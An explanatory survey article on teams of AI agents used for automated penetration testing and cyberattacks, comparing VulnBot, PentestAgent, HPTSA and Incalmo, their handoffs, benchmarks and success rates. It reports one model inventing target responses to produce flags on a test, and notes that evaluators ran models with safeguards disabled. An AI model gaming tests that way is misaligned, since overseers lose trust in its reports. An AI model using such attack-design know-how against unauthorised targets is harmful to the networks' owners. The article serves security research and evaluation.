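# Sequential and Collaborative Teams of AI Agents in Automated Cyberattacks

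## What it means for attack agents to work in sequence or together

In an automated cyberattack, software chooses and carries out most of the steps that a human intruder would otherwise take. Since 2023, researchers have built such software around large language models, which are AI systems that produce text and code in response to written instructions. Some of these attack systems use a single model throughout, but many divide the work among several AI agents with different jobs. The agents may work one after another or at the same time, and they may or may not pass on what they find.

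Most of the research concerns penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The field is young, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Real attackers also have reason to use these methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI developers increasingly report that attackers, some linked to states, use their models in offensive operations.

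### Agents and the stages of an attack

A language model on its own only returns text. In PentestGPT, an early system, the model could reason about an attack and track its progress, but a person had to run the commands and report the results. In an agent, ordinary software does this instead. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses an action, such as scanning a server. The software carries out the action and adds the output to the record, and the model chooses again.

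Counting agents requires a stricter definition than describing one. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model with a specific role, the authority to make decisions, and its own context window (the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at once). An attack agent also needs tools to act, so the working definition is a language model with a role, its own context window and tools.

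Any claim that teams of agents beat single agents, or the reverse, depends partly on how someone counts agents. PentestGPT-v2 has a separate summarising role, but its developers describe it as a single agent. ARACNE, another attack system, has a similar role, which Peng and colleagues count as an agent, so they class ARACNE as a multi-agent system. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) lists ARACNE among the single-agent systems.

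Security specialists usually describe an attack in stages. The first is reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns which machines and services a target exposes. The attacker then finds a weakness in one of them and exploits it to gain a foothold, meaning limited control over one machine. The attacker then gathers information inside the network, gains higher privileges and moves to other machines. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this division. The older Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages.

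The order of the stages depends on what each step needs. An attacker has to find a login page before testing it, and a password from a web server is useful only once the attacker knows of another machine that accepts it. But the order is less strict than it appears in the diagrams. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker who gains new privileges often has to go back to reconnaissance, because there is now more to see. A design that only moves forward doesn't allow this.

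### Why designers split the work

A single agent has to keep the overall plan, the exact syntax of the next command, and the tool output in one context, and in security work that output can be enormous. Peng and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. The agent may get stuck in a loop of blind trial and error, or the tool output may exceed the context window and crash the run.

Splitting the work among agents limits how much context each one has to process. Commonly, a planning agent keeps track of the whole attack and rarely interacts with the target, an executing agent receives only its current task, and a summarising agent condenses long logs before other agents read them. Designers may also give each executing agent a specialty and only the tools and instructions needed for it. Anthropic argues more generally that models tend to do better on tasks with several considerations when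 a separate model call handles each one.

When agents divide up an attack, each has only the information it gathers itself or receives from the others. Passing results from one agent to the next is called a handoff, and it often takes the form of a summary. Suppose a scanning agent finds the right server but leaves the software version out of its summary, and the next agent tries a method that works only on an older release. The attack fails even though each agent did its own job competently. This is a coordination failure, which results from how agents divide work or pass information rather than from one agent's lack of skill. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath describe a different kind of drawback, which is that messages between agents and shared memory give an adversary new places to interfere with the system itself.

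The case for splitting work among agents may also be weakening. Peng and colleagues observe that stronger models have eased the shortage of context that multi-agent designs were meant to address, and that single-agent designs are becoming more common. In their trial of fifteen systems on the same 22 challenges, single agents performed well on the easier ones.

### Timing and communication

Discussions of agent teams often merge two questions. The first is whether the agents work one after another or concurrently, meaning at the same time. The second is whether, and when, the agents receive what the others learn. The answers vary independently. For example, ten agents that attack the same target at once without any contact are concurrent, but they are hardly a team. Agents can also share a great deal of information without ever working at the same time, as when two agents take turns and write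 to a common log.

Four arrangements cover most of what designers have built.

| Arrangement | When the agents work | How information moves |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | One after another | Forward only: each agent starts from the output of the one before it |
| Orchestrator with specialists | In turn, or several at once | Through the centre: the orchestrator assigns tasks and receives the results |
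| Independent parallel runs | At once | Not at all: each agent attempts the whole task, and the operator keeps the best result |
| Collaborative team with shared memory | At once | In all directions during the work: agents read and write a common record |

In a pipeline, each agent receives information from its predecessor only once and cannot ask it questions. An orchestrator, an agent that plans and assigns work to the others, can ask follow-up questions and send a specialist agent back to reconnaissance. The specialists usually learn about each other's findings only if the orchestrator passes them on. In a collaborative team, agents share findings while they work, so a password that one agent finds can change what another does a minute later.

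The table leaves out agents that work one after another and share nothing, which amounts to retrying from scratch. This has the same chance of success as the same number of independent parallel attempts, but takes longer.

Anthropic's guide further divides concurrent work into "sectioning", where each model call handles a different part of the task, and "voting", where several calls attempt the same task. Independent parallel runs fall under voting, although an attack seldom needs an actual vote because one attempt that demonstrably works is enough. Real systems also mix the types. Pentest-AI, for example, runs three phases in order but adds a monitoring agent that can restart one agent or the whole session when something looks wrong.

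### Who decides which agent goes next

A system's orchestration is the set of rules that determine which agent works when, on what, and with what information. Peng and colleagues divide multi-agent systems by whether the designer sets the order of work in advance (a predefined path) or one of the agents chooses it as the attack unfolds (an agent-allocated path).

ARACNE follows a predefined path. A planner produces a plan, an interpreter turns each task into commands, a core agent runs them, and a summariser condenses the output and returns it to the planner. Agents working in a fixed order can therefore make more than one pass. According to Peng and colleagues, this kind of design keeps the overall picture separate from the details of the current task, which relieves pressure on the context window. It also narrows the model's choices, which makes its performance more stable. However, frequent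 communication loses information, and a summariser can make the loss worse. The fixed order is also inflexible, and an error at one step carries into every later step unless something monitors the steps and provides a fallback.

Peng and colleagues' examples of the agent-allocated path include AutoPentest, where a supervisor picks a specialist for each task in the plan, and PTFusion, where a master agent chooses between a reconnaissance agent and an attack agent. This design lets the executing agents specialise more narrowly. The system can also adapt to what it finds, and the master agent can revise the plan after judging the results. The weakness is that the system depends heavily on the master agent. After many rounds that agent has a lot of context to process, and if it then hallucinates (treats something false as fact), the whole system may follow it down what Peng and colleagues call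 a "rabbit hole". More elaborate teams also bring more uncertainty and more chances to lose information between agents.

Both designs lose information, but they differ in where an error does damage. An orchestrator can catch a specialist's mistake, but in the basic design nothing checks for the orchestrator's own mistakes.

A few systems take a middle approach, keeping a fixed list of stages but adding written conditions for going back. RefPentester has seven stages and evaluates each result to determine which comes next. Anthropic generally advises using predefined paths for well-defined tasks and model-driven decisions for tasks whose steps can't be predicted. An attack doesn't fit neatly into either category because its stages are familiar but the steps within them are not.

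### Handoffs, repeated attempts and speed

Some consequences of these arrangements are plain arithmetic. The numbers here are invented and describe no real system.

If a pipeline has five handoffs and each succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This assumes that every handoff is necessary, that handoffs fail independently, and that nobody repairs a failure. The last assumption matters most. If the system detects each failed handoff and retries it once, again with a 90% chance of success, each handoff succeeds 99% of the time and all five succeed about 95% of the time. A check between stages can therefore help more than a modest improvement in any one agent, provided the check reliably detects failures.

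Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise the chance of success. If one attempt at a task succeeds half the time, three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. Researchers report this figure as pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that someone can recognise a success.

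Repeated attempts may not be independent. Suppose a model always solves half of the targets and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, but three attempts are no better than one. Copies of the same model share the same gaps in knowledge, so the real gain from repetition will usually fall between zero and the gain expected from independent attempts. Recognising success can also be hard. Evaluators call a finding validated when an agent has correctly identified a weakness and a working test has confirmed it. Without that confirmation, three runs may only produce three times as many false alarms. Three attempts also cost about three times as much as one, so it is unfair to compare a team with a single run of a single agent.

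The third calculation concerns speed. Suppose 60% of a job, measured by the time one agent would need, has to happen in order, and the other 40% can be divided freely. With n agents, the job takes 0.6 + 0.4/n of the original time. Four agents are about 1.43 times as fast as one, ten are about 1.56 times as fast, and no number of agents can exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67 times. This formula, known as Amdahl's law, assumes a fixed amount of work, agents of equal speed and no time lost to coordination. Real agents spend time reading each other's messages, which makes the formula overestimate the team's speed. But it can also underestimate that speed if one agent's discovery spares another a long search, because the total work then shrinks and the 1.67 limit no longer applies. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens in practice.

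### What the tests measure and what they leave out

Most measurements of attack agents come from practice targets. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent succeeds if it recovers a hidden string, the flag, so scoring is easy and the result is hard to dispute. But such a challenge typically consists of one service in one container (a sealed-off software environment), and Peng and colleagues conclude that it tests command of particular techniques and cannot support claims about planning a whole attack. One small service also leaves little work for several agents to divide.

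Penetration-test benchmarks go further. Some provide a complete machine that the agent must enter from outside and gradually take over. Others connect several machines, so the agent must go through one to reach the next. Other benchmarks use known vulnerabilities in real software, or isolate one stage and give the agent the access it would have had by then. Single-stage tests are good at locating a weak skill, but, as Peng and colleagues note, they cut off the flow of information between stages, so they cannot detect a bad handoff.

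Scores also depend on what the agent knows at the start. In white-box testing it has the target's source code, while in black-box testing it has only what the system exposes. He et al. argue that pass-or-fail scores cannot separate real capability from adaptation to a particular test, and that capture-the-flag targets tend to overestimate what agents could do in the real world. To capture more than pass or fail, some benchmarks give credit for milestones, so an agent that fails at the last step scores higher than one that fails at the first.

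Memorisation is another problem, since many challenges and their solutions are public and may be in a model's training data. In one analysis that Peng and colleagues cite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, invented the target's responses instead of interacting with it during parts of 38.4% of its runs on an older set of challenges, and sometimes produced the flag that way. Tests can also underestimate what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions outside groups that reportedly used scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work, to get more capability from some models than pre-release tests had shown. Multi-agent orchestration is one form of scaffolding, so a test of a model alone may miss what a team of agents built on it can do.

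Practice targets have mostly lacked an opponent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs larger tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry an attack from first access to a final goal. Earlier in 2026, the institute acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off alerts. Liu and colleagues found that earlier tests of movement inside a network mostly used small networks or fixed attack paths. They built eight larger networks with 156 internal machines in total, some with host defences and honeypots, which are decoys that expose an intruder. The best system they tested, GPT-5.5 running in the coding tool Codex, solved 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks. The agents also triggered honeypots and left signs that a defender could have noticed.

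In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. This answers the familiar objection that agents succeed only where someone has left a route for them to find. It does not show whether the models could avoid detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

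Some evaluators now test stealth directly. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, includes evasion among the short challenges in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and examines complete attack workflows in a separate suite. Leaving stealth out of a test matters more for teams than for single agents. Several agents probing a network at once would presumably trigger more alerts than one, and a test with no penalty for alerts measures the team's extra speed but not its greater risk of detection.

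## VulnBot: specialists that hand work on from phase to phase

*VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, January 2025) describes a penetration-testing system of the same name, which is one of the clearest examples of a sequential pipeline. It is an early design. The field has moved from text-only systems, through tool-using and multi-agent ones, to models trained by reinforcement learning, according to He and colleagues, who class VulnBot among the multi-agent systems. Its language models date from 2024, so the comparisons within each experiment matter more than the absolute scores.

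Kong and colleagues began by studying how single models fail. They ran two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B, 220 times on basic penetration-test exercises and sorted 203 failures by cause. Lost context caused the largest share, 42%. During exploitation, for example, the models often lost information about machines they had already scanned. Tool failures and wrong command parameters each accounted for about a fifth.

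### Three phases and a task graph

VulnBot divides an attack into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation. The scanning phase looks for vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes in the services that reconnaissance has found. Kong and colleagues started with five phases but cut them to three because details from the early phases were often lost before the later phases could use them.

Each phase uses the same roles. A planner decides what to do, a generator turns the next task into a command, and an executor, which is ordinary software, runs the command and returns the output. When the phase ends, a summariser writes up the results for the next phase's planner.

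The planner keeps its plan as a task graph. Each task has an instruction and a list of the tasks that must come first. Once the task has run, it also has a result and a note of whether it succeeded. For example, searching a machine's files and listing its running programs both depend on first logging in to the machine, but neither depends on the other. The graph contains no loops, so there is always a valid order for the tasks. After each task, the planner judges the outcome and revises the plan, keeping the completed tasks and replacing those that failed.

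In this design, each planner reads a short summary instead of the whole history, which addresses the most common failure in the single-model runs. The phases run in a predictable order, and each leaves a written result that a person can inspect. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, describes a tradeoff in which every fresh start reduces the load on the agent's context but can lose information at the handoff.

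### What a handoff keeps and drops

Reconnaissance produces raw tool output, which can be very long, and a record of what each task tried. VulnBot may condense this material twice before scanning begins. If the output of one command exceeds 8,000 characters, a model first extracts what looks important. At the end of the phase, the summariser turns the results of the successful tasks into ordinary prose. According to *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), VulnBot limits this summary to 1,000 words.

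The summary should keep the target's address, open ports, operating system and software versions. It also records the current access, such as whether VulnBot controls an ordinary user account. It leaves out failed attempts, anything the model considered unimportant and most of the raw output. The scanning agent could repeat a search if it had steps left, but it would have no reason to look for a detail missing from the summary.

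Work passes through two handoffs between reconnaissance and exploitation. *xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that keeps VulnBot's three phases, and gives that system's summarising procedure. The summariser reads the finished tasks of the phase that just ended. A reconnaissance detail that no scanning task used can therefore be lost before exploitation begins, even if both summaries are accurate.

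*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this kind of loss in small artificial worlds with hidden rules, unrelated to cyberattacks. One agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In a chain of eight other agents, each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. At the end, the chain knew about as much as the single agent had known after four rounds.

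In further experiments, changing the agent caused no loss if the new one received the full record. Compressing the record once caused some loss, and repeatedly summarising earlier summaries caused more. When Liu let each writer consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little.

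Liu attributes the loss to notes containing only what their writers have already worked out. This explanation also fits an attack, where an odd detail from reconnaissance may matter only after scanning turns up something else. The size of the loss doesn't carry over to VulnBot, because it has only two handoffs and much longer summaries. Handoffs can also distort information without omitting it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a handoff in simulated office work could turn a firm requirement into a caveat, which the next agent then ignored.

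### What Kong and colleagues measured

The main test used AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-test tasks, with 22 basic exercises and 11 known vulnerabilities in real software. The tasks are divided into 210 subtasks. Kong and colleagues ran each task five times, with at most 15 steps per run, which gave VulnBot five steps per phase. They compared VulnBot with the same models working alone and with a version of PentestGPT in which software replaced the human operator.

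| Model and system | Tasks completed (of 33) | Subtasks completed at least once (of 210) | Subtask completions over five runs (of 1,050) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B alone | 3 | 103 | 260 |
| Llama 3.1-405B in PentestGPT | 3 | 84 | 181 |
| Llama 3.1-405B in VulnBot | 10 | 145 | 524 |
| Llama 3.3-70B alone | 2 | 94 | 332 |
| Llama 3.3-70B in PentestGPT | 2 | 73 | 239 |
| Llama 3.3-70B in VulnBot | 6 | 125 | 465 |

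VulnBot tripled the number of completed tasks with both models. Because the model stays the same within each comparison, the gain comes from the surrounding system. Kong and colleagues also list 7 completed tasks for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they took that figure from AutoPenBench's developers, who allowed 30 steps on the basic exercises and 60 on the real vulnerabilities. Because the model and the step limits both differ, that figure is of little use for judging the pipeline.

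The headline rate of 30.3% (10 of 33 tasks) also overstates VulnBot's reliability. With the larger model, only 19 of its 165 runs (11.5%) reached the end, so it completed each of those 10 tasks in fewer than two of five attempts on average. VulnBot still did much better than the plain model, which finished 7 runs. But VulnBot makes several model calls per step to plan, write commands and check results, so the same number of steps does not give the two systems the same budget.

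### The sequence, the model and the added knowledge

Kong and colleagues tested which parts of VulnBot mattered by removing them one at a time and rerunning the 11 tasks with real vulnerabilities. The full system completed 55 subtasks and three whole tasks. It completed 37 subtasks without the task graph, 32 without specialised roles and 27 without the summariser. None of these reduced versions completed a whole task.

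The result for the summariser is the most informative, because the plain model had completed 29 subtasks on the same tasks. Dividing an attack into phases without passing on the results was therefore no better than leaving it undivided. This is good evidence that a pipeline depends on its handoffs. No version let the specialists work at the same time or consult each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pipeline is better than other arrangements.

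Other gains came from the model. In xOffense, Phung and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on material that included write-ups from more than 1,000 practice machines. The fine-tuned model completed 24 of the 33 AutoPenBench tasks (72.7%), while VulnBot completed 10. Without the extra training, Qwen3-32B also completed 10. xOffense changed the prompts too, but Phung and colleagues credit most of the improvement to fine-tuning. Both systems used the same three-phase sequence, so the sequence can't explain the difference.

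Added knowledge helped VulnBot in a separate test on six complete practice machines. With Llama 3.1-405B alone, its best run on a machine called WestWild completed 57% of the subtasks. When Kong and colleagues also gave the planner a searchable store of public security guides, VulnBot took over the whole machine.

### PentestAgent's four agents

*PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the dependence on a single summary. The first of its four agents gathers information about the target, the second searches online for relevant weaknesses and attack methods, the third chooses among them, and the fourth carries out the attack. The agents save their findings in databases that later agents can query, so the last agent can look up the target's address or a software version even if the previous agent didn't mention it. It still can't look up something that the first agent never recorded.

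On 67 targets, PentestAgent succeeded 74.2% of the time with GPT-4 and 60.6% with the older GPT-3.5. Fifty of those targets were easy, and most reproduced one known vulnerability each. Shen and colleagues also scored each stage separately, but they assumed that the earlier stages had succeeded. The stage scores therefore do not measure how errors build up along the chain, a limitation that Peng and colleagues identify in single-stage tests. Shen and colleagues did not test the pipeline with any agent removed, since their component study only swapped one language model for another.

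PentestAgent sometimes identified the web server but missed the vulnerable plug-in running on it. In the attack stage, a wrong command could lead the agent to conclude that the attack code had a bug, and it would then spend its remaining effort fixing code that already worked.

### How errors accumulate

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of accumulating errors. Their PentestEval consists of 12 vulnerable web systems, most of which require several steps in sequence. For reference, they built a simple pipeline that passes each stage's output directly to the next, without a central planner. Using GPT-4o, it succeeded in 31% of runs.

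They then replaced the output of its early stages with correct answers from human experts. A correct list of the target's weaknesses raised the success rate to 50%. Also correcting the next stage, which discards weaknesses that don't apply, raised it to 53%, and adding the right choice of what to attack next raised it to 67%. The same model wrote the attack code throughout, so many of its original failures came from faulty input from the earlier stages. With correct input, it still failed in a third of runs.

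When one stage misses a finding, later stages usually don't recover it. One PentestEval target was a reporting application built on a popular software framework. Most models searched for flaws in the framework and overlooked well-documented flaws in the application itself. Later stages couldn't select those flaws because they weren't on the list of weaknesses. On another target, an early success revealed a hidden page that offered a way in. The plain pipeline added the page to its list, because its workflow allows updates when an attack reveals something new. PentestAgent received the same information but never used it and continued with its predefined routine.

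VulnBot and PentestAgent succeeded in only 6% and 3% of runs on this benchmark with the same GPT-4o model. Yang and colleagues blame broad instructions that leave the intermediate steps to the model instead of requiring an explicit result from each. The comparison favours the plain pipeline, which follows the benchmark's own division into stages. Every system also started with a ready-made profile of the target, which made VulnBot's reconnaissance phase less useful. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that more elaborate planning improves a pipeline. They also suggest that PentestAgent's 74.2% on its developers' targets depended heavily on those targets requiring few steps.

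Replanning partly answers the objection. If a command fails, VulnBot's planner can correct it or try another approach, so one bad command need not ruin the attack. But this works only for errors the planner detects. A missed weakness doesn't appear in the graph as a failed task, and if the model misreads an output as a success, nothing prompts a second attempt. Replanning also happens only within a phase. VulnBot's published design has no way to return to reconnaissance when exploitation turns up something unexpected, and five steps per phase leave little room for repairs.

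A fixed order also slows the attack. If VulnBot finds a working password in the first minute of reconnaissance, it still has to finish scanning before it can start exploitation. The task graph shows which tasks are independent of each other, but VulnBot works through them one at a time.

### The weakest phase sets the limit

A pipeline suits attacks in which each step needs the result of the one before. Waiting matters less in these attacks, because an exploitation agent has nothing useful to do until it has a weakness to exploit. But every phase has to succeed, so the system's success rate can be no higher than that of its worst phase.

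VulnBot's 165 runs with Llama 3.1-405B show how strict this limit is. Nine runs failed in reconnaissance, 32 in scanning and 105 in exploitation. So 95% of runs got through reconnaissance, 79% of those got through scanning, and only 15% of those completed exploitation. Even if the first two phases had never failed, VulnBot would have finished only about 15% of its runs at the same exploitation success rate, instead of 11.5%. Better early work might have helped more than this estimate suggests, because a poor summary from an earlier phase may have caused some of the 105 exploitation failures.

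The weakest phase also varies with the target. On PentestAgent's hard targets, GPT-4 completed reconnaissance only half the time, so many attacks ran into problems before the exploitation phase. Averages across phases can hide such a bottleneck. VulnBot's three success rates average 63%, more than five times the share of runs that reached the end.

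## HPTSA and Incalmo: a planner that sends specialists to work

HPTSA and Incalmo each have an orchestrator that chooses every task after seeing earlier results, so an attack can change direction or return to an earlier stage. VulnBot, by contrast, always moves from reconnaissance to scanning to exploitation, whatever it finds. HPTSA looks for a weakness in a single website, where an attacker has many possibilities to try. Incalmo moves through networks of dozens of machines, where an attacker often has to control one machine before reaching the next.

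### How HPTSA chooses a specialist

HPTSA stands for "hierarchical planning and task-specific agents". Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), at the University of Illinois, first described it in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, and Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title.

A planner explores the website and decides which pages and kinds of weakness look promising. It sends instructions to a team manager, which picks one of six specialists. Four each handle one type of web weakness, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker gets the site's database to run commands entered in an input field. Another specialist operates an automated scanner, and the last is a generalist. Each specialist has its own prompt and tools and a few reference documents.

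The specialists don't communicate with each other. When one finishes, the manager reads the result and can send the same specialist back with more detailed instructions or try a different one. The Illinois group had seen that single agents had trouble switching from one type of attack to another. In HPTSA the manager does the switching, so each specialist can concentrate on one type.

Zhu and colleagues describe a run against a small content-management system. The manager sent in the script-injection specialist three times. On its first attempt, the specialist stopped early with a list of ideas. On the second, it exploited a flaw other than the one under test, and on the third it found the right one. The database specialist then failed three times, but its attempts drew attention to the administration page. The manager told another specialist to focus on that page, and that specialist exploited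 a second flaw on its first attempt.

### Results on 14 recent weaknesses

Zhu and colleagues tested HPTSA on copies of 14 web applications whose vulnerabilities were published between February and May 2024. The training data for their version of GPT-4 ended in December 2023, so the model could not have memorised these vulnerabilities. The agents received no description of them. This imitates a zero-day attack, which uses a vulnerability the system's operator doesn't know about.

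HPTSA with GPT-4 exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities within five attempts. A single GPT-4 agent that was told about each vulnerability in advance exploited up to 1.8 times as many, or about 75%. MetaGPT, a general-purpose multi-agent system, and two conventional security tools exploited none. Having several agents was therefore not enough, but MetaGPT differs from HPTSA in too many ways to tell which difference explains its failure.

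Older accounts of HPTSA often give a success rate of 53%, within a factor of 1.4 of the informed agent's. Those figures come from Fang and colleagues, whose benchmark nominally had 15 vulnerabilities. The revised benchmark has some different targets and includes only vulnerabilities that the researchers could exploit by hand.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 42% is mainly of historical interest. The comparisons between versions of the system are more useful. The table gives the published figures for HPTSA and MetaGPT. The other figures are calculated from ratios that Zhu and colleagues report.

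| System, using GPT-4 | Success in one attempt | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HPTSA | 18% | 42% |
| HPTSA without the reference documents | about 9% | about 34% |
| HPTSA with generalists instead of specialists | about 9% | about 21% |
| HPTSA with specialists chosen at random | about 1% | about 7% |
| Single agent without a description of the weakness | about 4% | about 21% |
| MetaGPT | 0% | 0% |

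Each of the 14 targets is worth 7 percentage points, so the documents' effect on the five-attempt score is roughly one target. The other differences are more informative. Specialists chosen at random did worse than the single agent, and a planner and manager directing generalists reached about as many targets in five attempts as the single agent did. HPTSA therefore seems to have reached more targets because it sent the right specialist to the right page.

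Switching to o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, did not help. HPTSA's success rate within five attempts was 36%. The reference documents, which had helped GPT-4, now led to errors. In 30% of attempts, the agents copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the website, and often requested pages that didn't exist.

### How much repeated attempts explain

Part of HPTSA's lead might come from trying more often, because one HPTSA attempt contains many smaller ones. In the run against the content-management system, specialists made nine visits, which together counted as a single attempt.

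The results partly support this. HPTSA's success rate was 4.3 times the single agent's when each had one attempt, but the single agent did slightly better with five attempts than HPTSA did with one. Repetition doesn't explain the whole difference, though, since HPTSA's success rate was still 2.0 times the single agent's when both had five attempts.

The costs also suggest that repeated attempts don't fully explain HPTSA's advantage. An HPTSA run cost $4.39 on average, and a run of the single agent cost $3.52 in an earlier study where it knew the weakness. If the agent cost about the same without that knowledge, five of its attempts would cost four times as much as the single HPTSA run they roughly matched. Zhu and colleagues didn't run the most useful comparison, which would give one agent the same documents and tools and let it make nine short visits, with notes from each.

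HPTSA's attempts were far from independent. If every target were equally hard and each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 63% of the time, but the actual rate was 42%. HPTSA failed every attempt on some targets. Two of these had weaknesses at addresses that were difficult or impossible to find by browsing the site, so sending more specialists to the visible pages could not help.

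*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark from the same group, raises further doubts. It tested the HPTSA design on 40 critical web vulnerabilities, using GPT-4o. HPTSA did much better than a simple agent built for capture-the-flag challenges, but AutoGPT, a general-purpose single agent that criticises its last step before planning the next, had the best success rate within five attempts. AutoGPT also cost less, at $0.80 to $1.00 per task compared with $1.70 for the team.

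When the team had no description of the weakness, 68% of its successes involved access to a database. The researchers credit an automatic testing tool they had given the database specialist, so a good tool may explain much of what looks like teamwork. The exact success rates are uncertain, because the CVE-Bench paper gives the highest rate when the weakness was described as 13% in one place and 25% in another. *CyberEvolver*, a 2026 paper on self-improving attack agents, also notes that a later audit found validity problems in the original scoring.

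### Incalmo separates decisions from commands

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo after finding that language models were poor at attacking whole networks. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) set up ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One follows public reports of the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax and has 48 databases behind its web servers. Another resembles a pipeline operator's network, where the goal is to reach the machines that control physical equipment.

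Models that had to write their own commands almost always failed. In the best result, Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied one of 25 files from one network in one run. In a later version of the study, Singer and colleagues examined the logs of the strongest system that didn't use Incalmo, on the two networks where it did best. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90% of its tasks were irrelevant to the attack, and it used incorrect commands for 6 to 41% of the relevant ones. Long outputs also filled the context, and one command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

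In Incalmo, the planning model chooses among five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information and copying data out. Separate programs work out the commands for each task and run them. The planner can combine tasks in a short program, for example to scan every network it knows about.

Incalmo also keeps a shared record of the machines, services and login details found during the attack. A separate component uses this record to suggest routes to a target. The planner queries both when it needs a fact, rather than keeping everything in its context. The record retains details whose importance isn't yet clear, which VulnBot's summaries can drop.

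It is debatable whether Incalmo is a team. Its standard task programs follow fixed procedures and contain no language model, so they are tools, and the planner is the only agent. Two papers, one by He and colleagues and one by Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, nevertheless list it as a multi-agent system.

### What the layer added

The first version of the study used the ten original networks and several models. The later version compared Incalmo with the best earlier system on 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines, with both systems using Claude Sonnet 4. A critical asset is a sensitive file or important machine that the attacker is supposed to reach.

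| Test | Result | Without Incalmo | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 networks, several models | At least one critical asset | 1 network | 9 networks |
| 10 networks, several models | All critical assets | 0 networks | 5 networks |
| 40 networks, Claude Sonnet 4 | At least one critical asset | 3 networks | 37 networks |
| 40 networks, Claude Sonnet 4 | All critical assets | 0 networks | 9 networks |

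Repeated attempts can't explain this difference. Both systems had five 75-minute trials on each of the 40 networks. Incalmo obtained at least one critical asset in all five trials on 28 networks, while the system without it did not do so on any network.

To find out which components mattered, Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo and reran the ten original networks with ten models. In one version, they replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 lower-level ones, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular program. The planner could still query the common record and the route service, but no model obtained a critical asset on any network. In another, the planner kept the high-level tasks but could not query the record or the route service. It still succeeded on some networks, but on one to five fewer than with the full system, depending on the model.

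The high-level tasks therefore made the largest difference, because each choice on this shorter menu started a complete and reliable procedure. A fixed menu was not enough by itself, since the 19 lower-level tasks also formed one.

Singer and colleagues also came close to testing teamwork directly. They replaced the task programs with agents that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same model as the planner. The system failed on all three networks they tried when every program was replaced, but succeeded on all three when only the program for moving between machines was replaced. Results with Claude Sonnet 4 were similar. The fully replaced version, which most resembled a team of agents, probably failed because errors built up from one agent to the next. The test was strict, since each agent had only ten interactions per task, and stronger models might do better.

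The simpler set of actions thus explains Incalmo's gains better than teamwork does, but it also limits how far the results apply. He and colleagues find that restricting an agent's possible actions helps specialised attack systems, but that these systems' gains are largely confined to narrow classes of task. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these test networks in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. Peng and colleagues add that test networks of this kind are still too small and static to support conclusions about large companies.

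Newer models need Incalmo less, at least on some networks. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed the Equifax simulation without it in two of five trials. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had only standard open-source tools and recognised the weakness without looking it up. But on five of the nine networks in Anthropic's test, the model made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

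### Steps that depend on earlier access

HPTSA's specialists mostly explore alternatives. A site may have a database flaw whether or not it has a script flaw, so several specialists could look for them at the same time. But the manager could then no longer use one specialist's result to direct the next.

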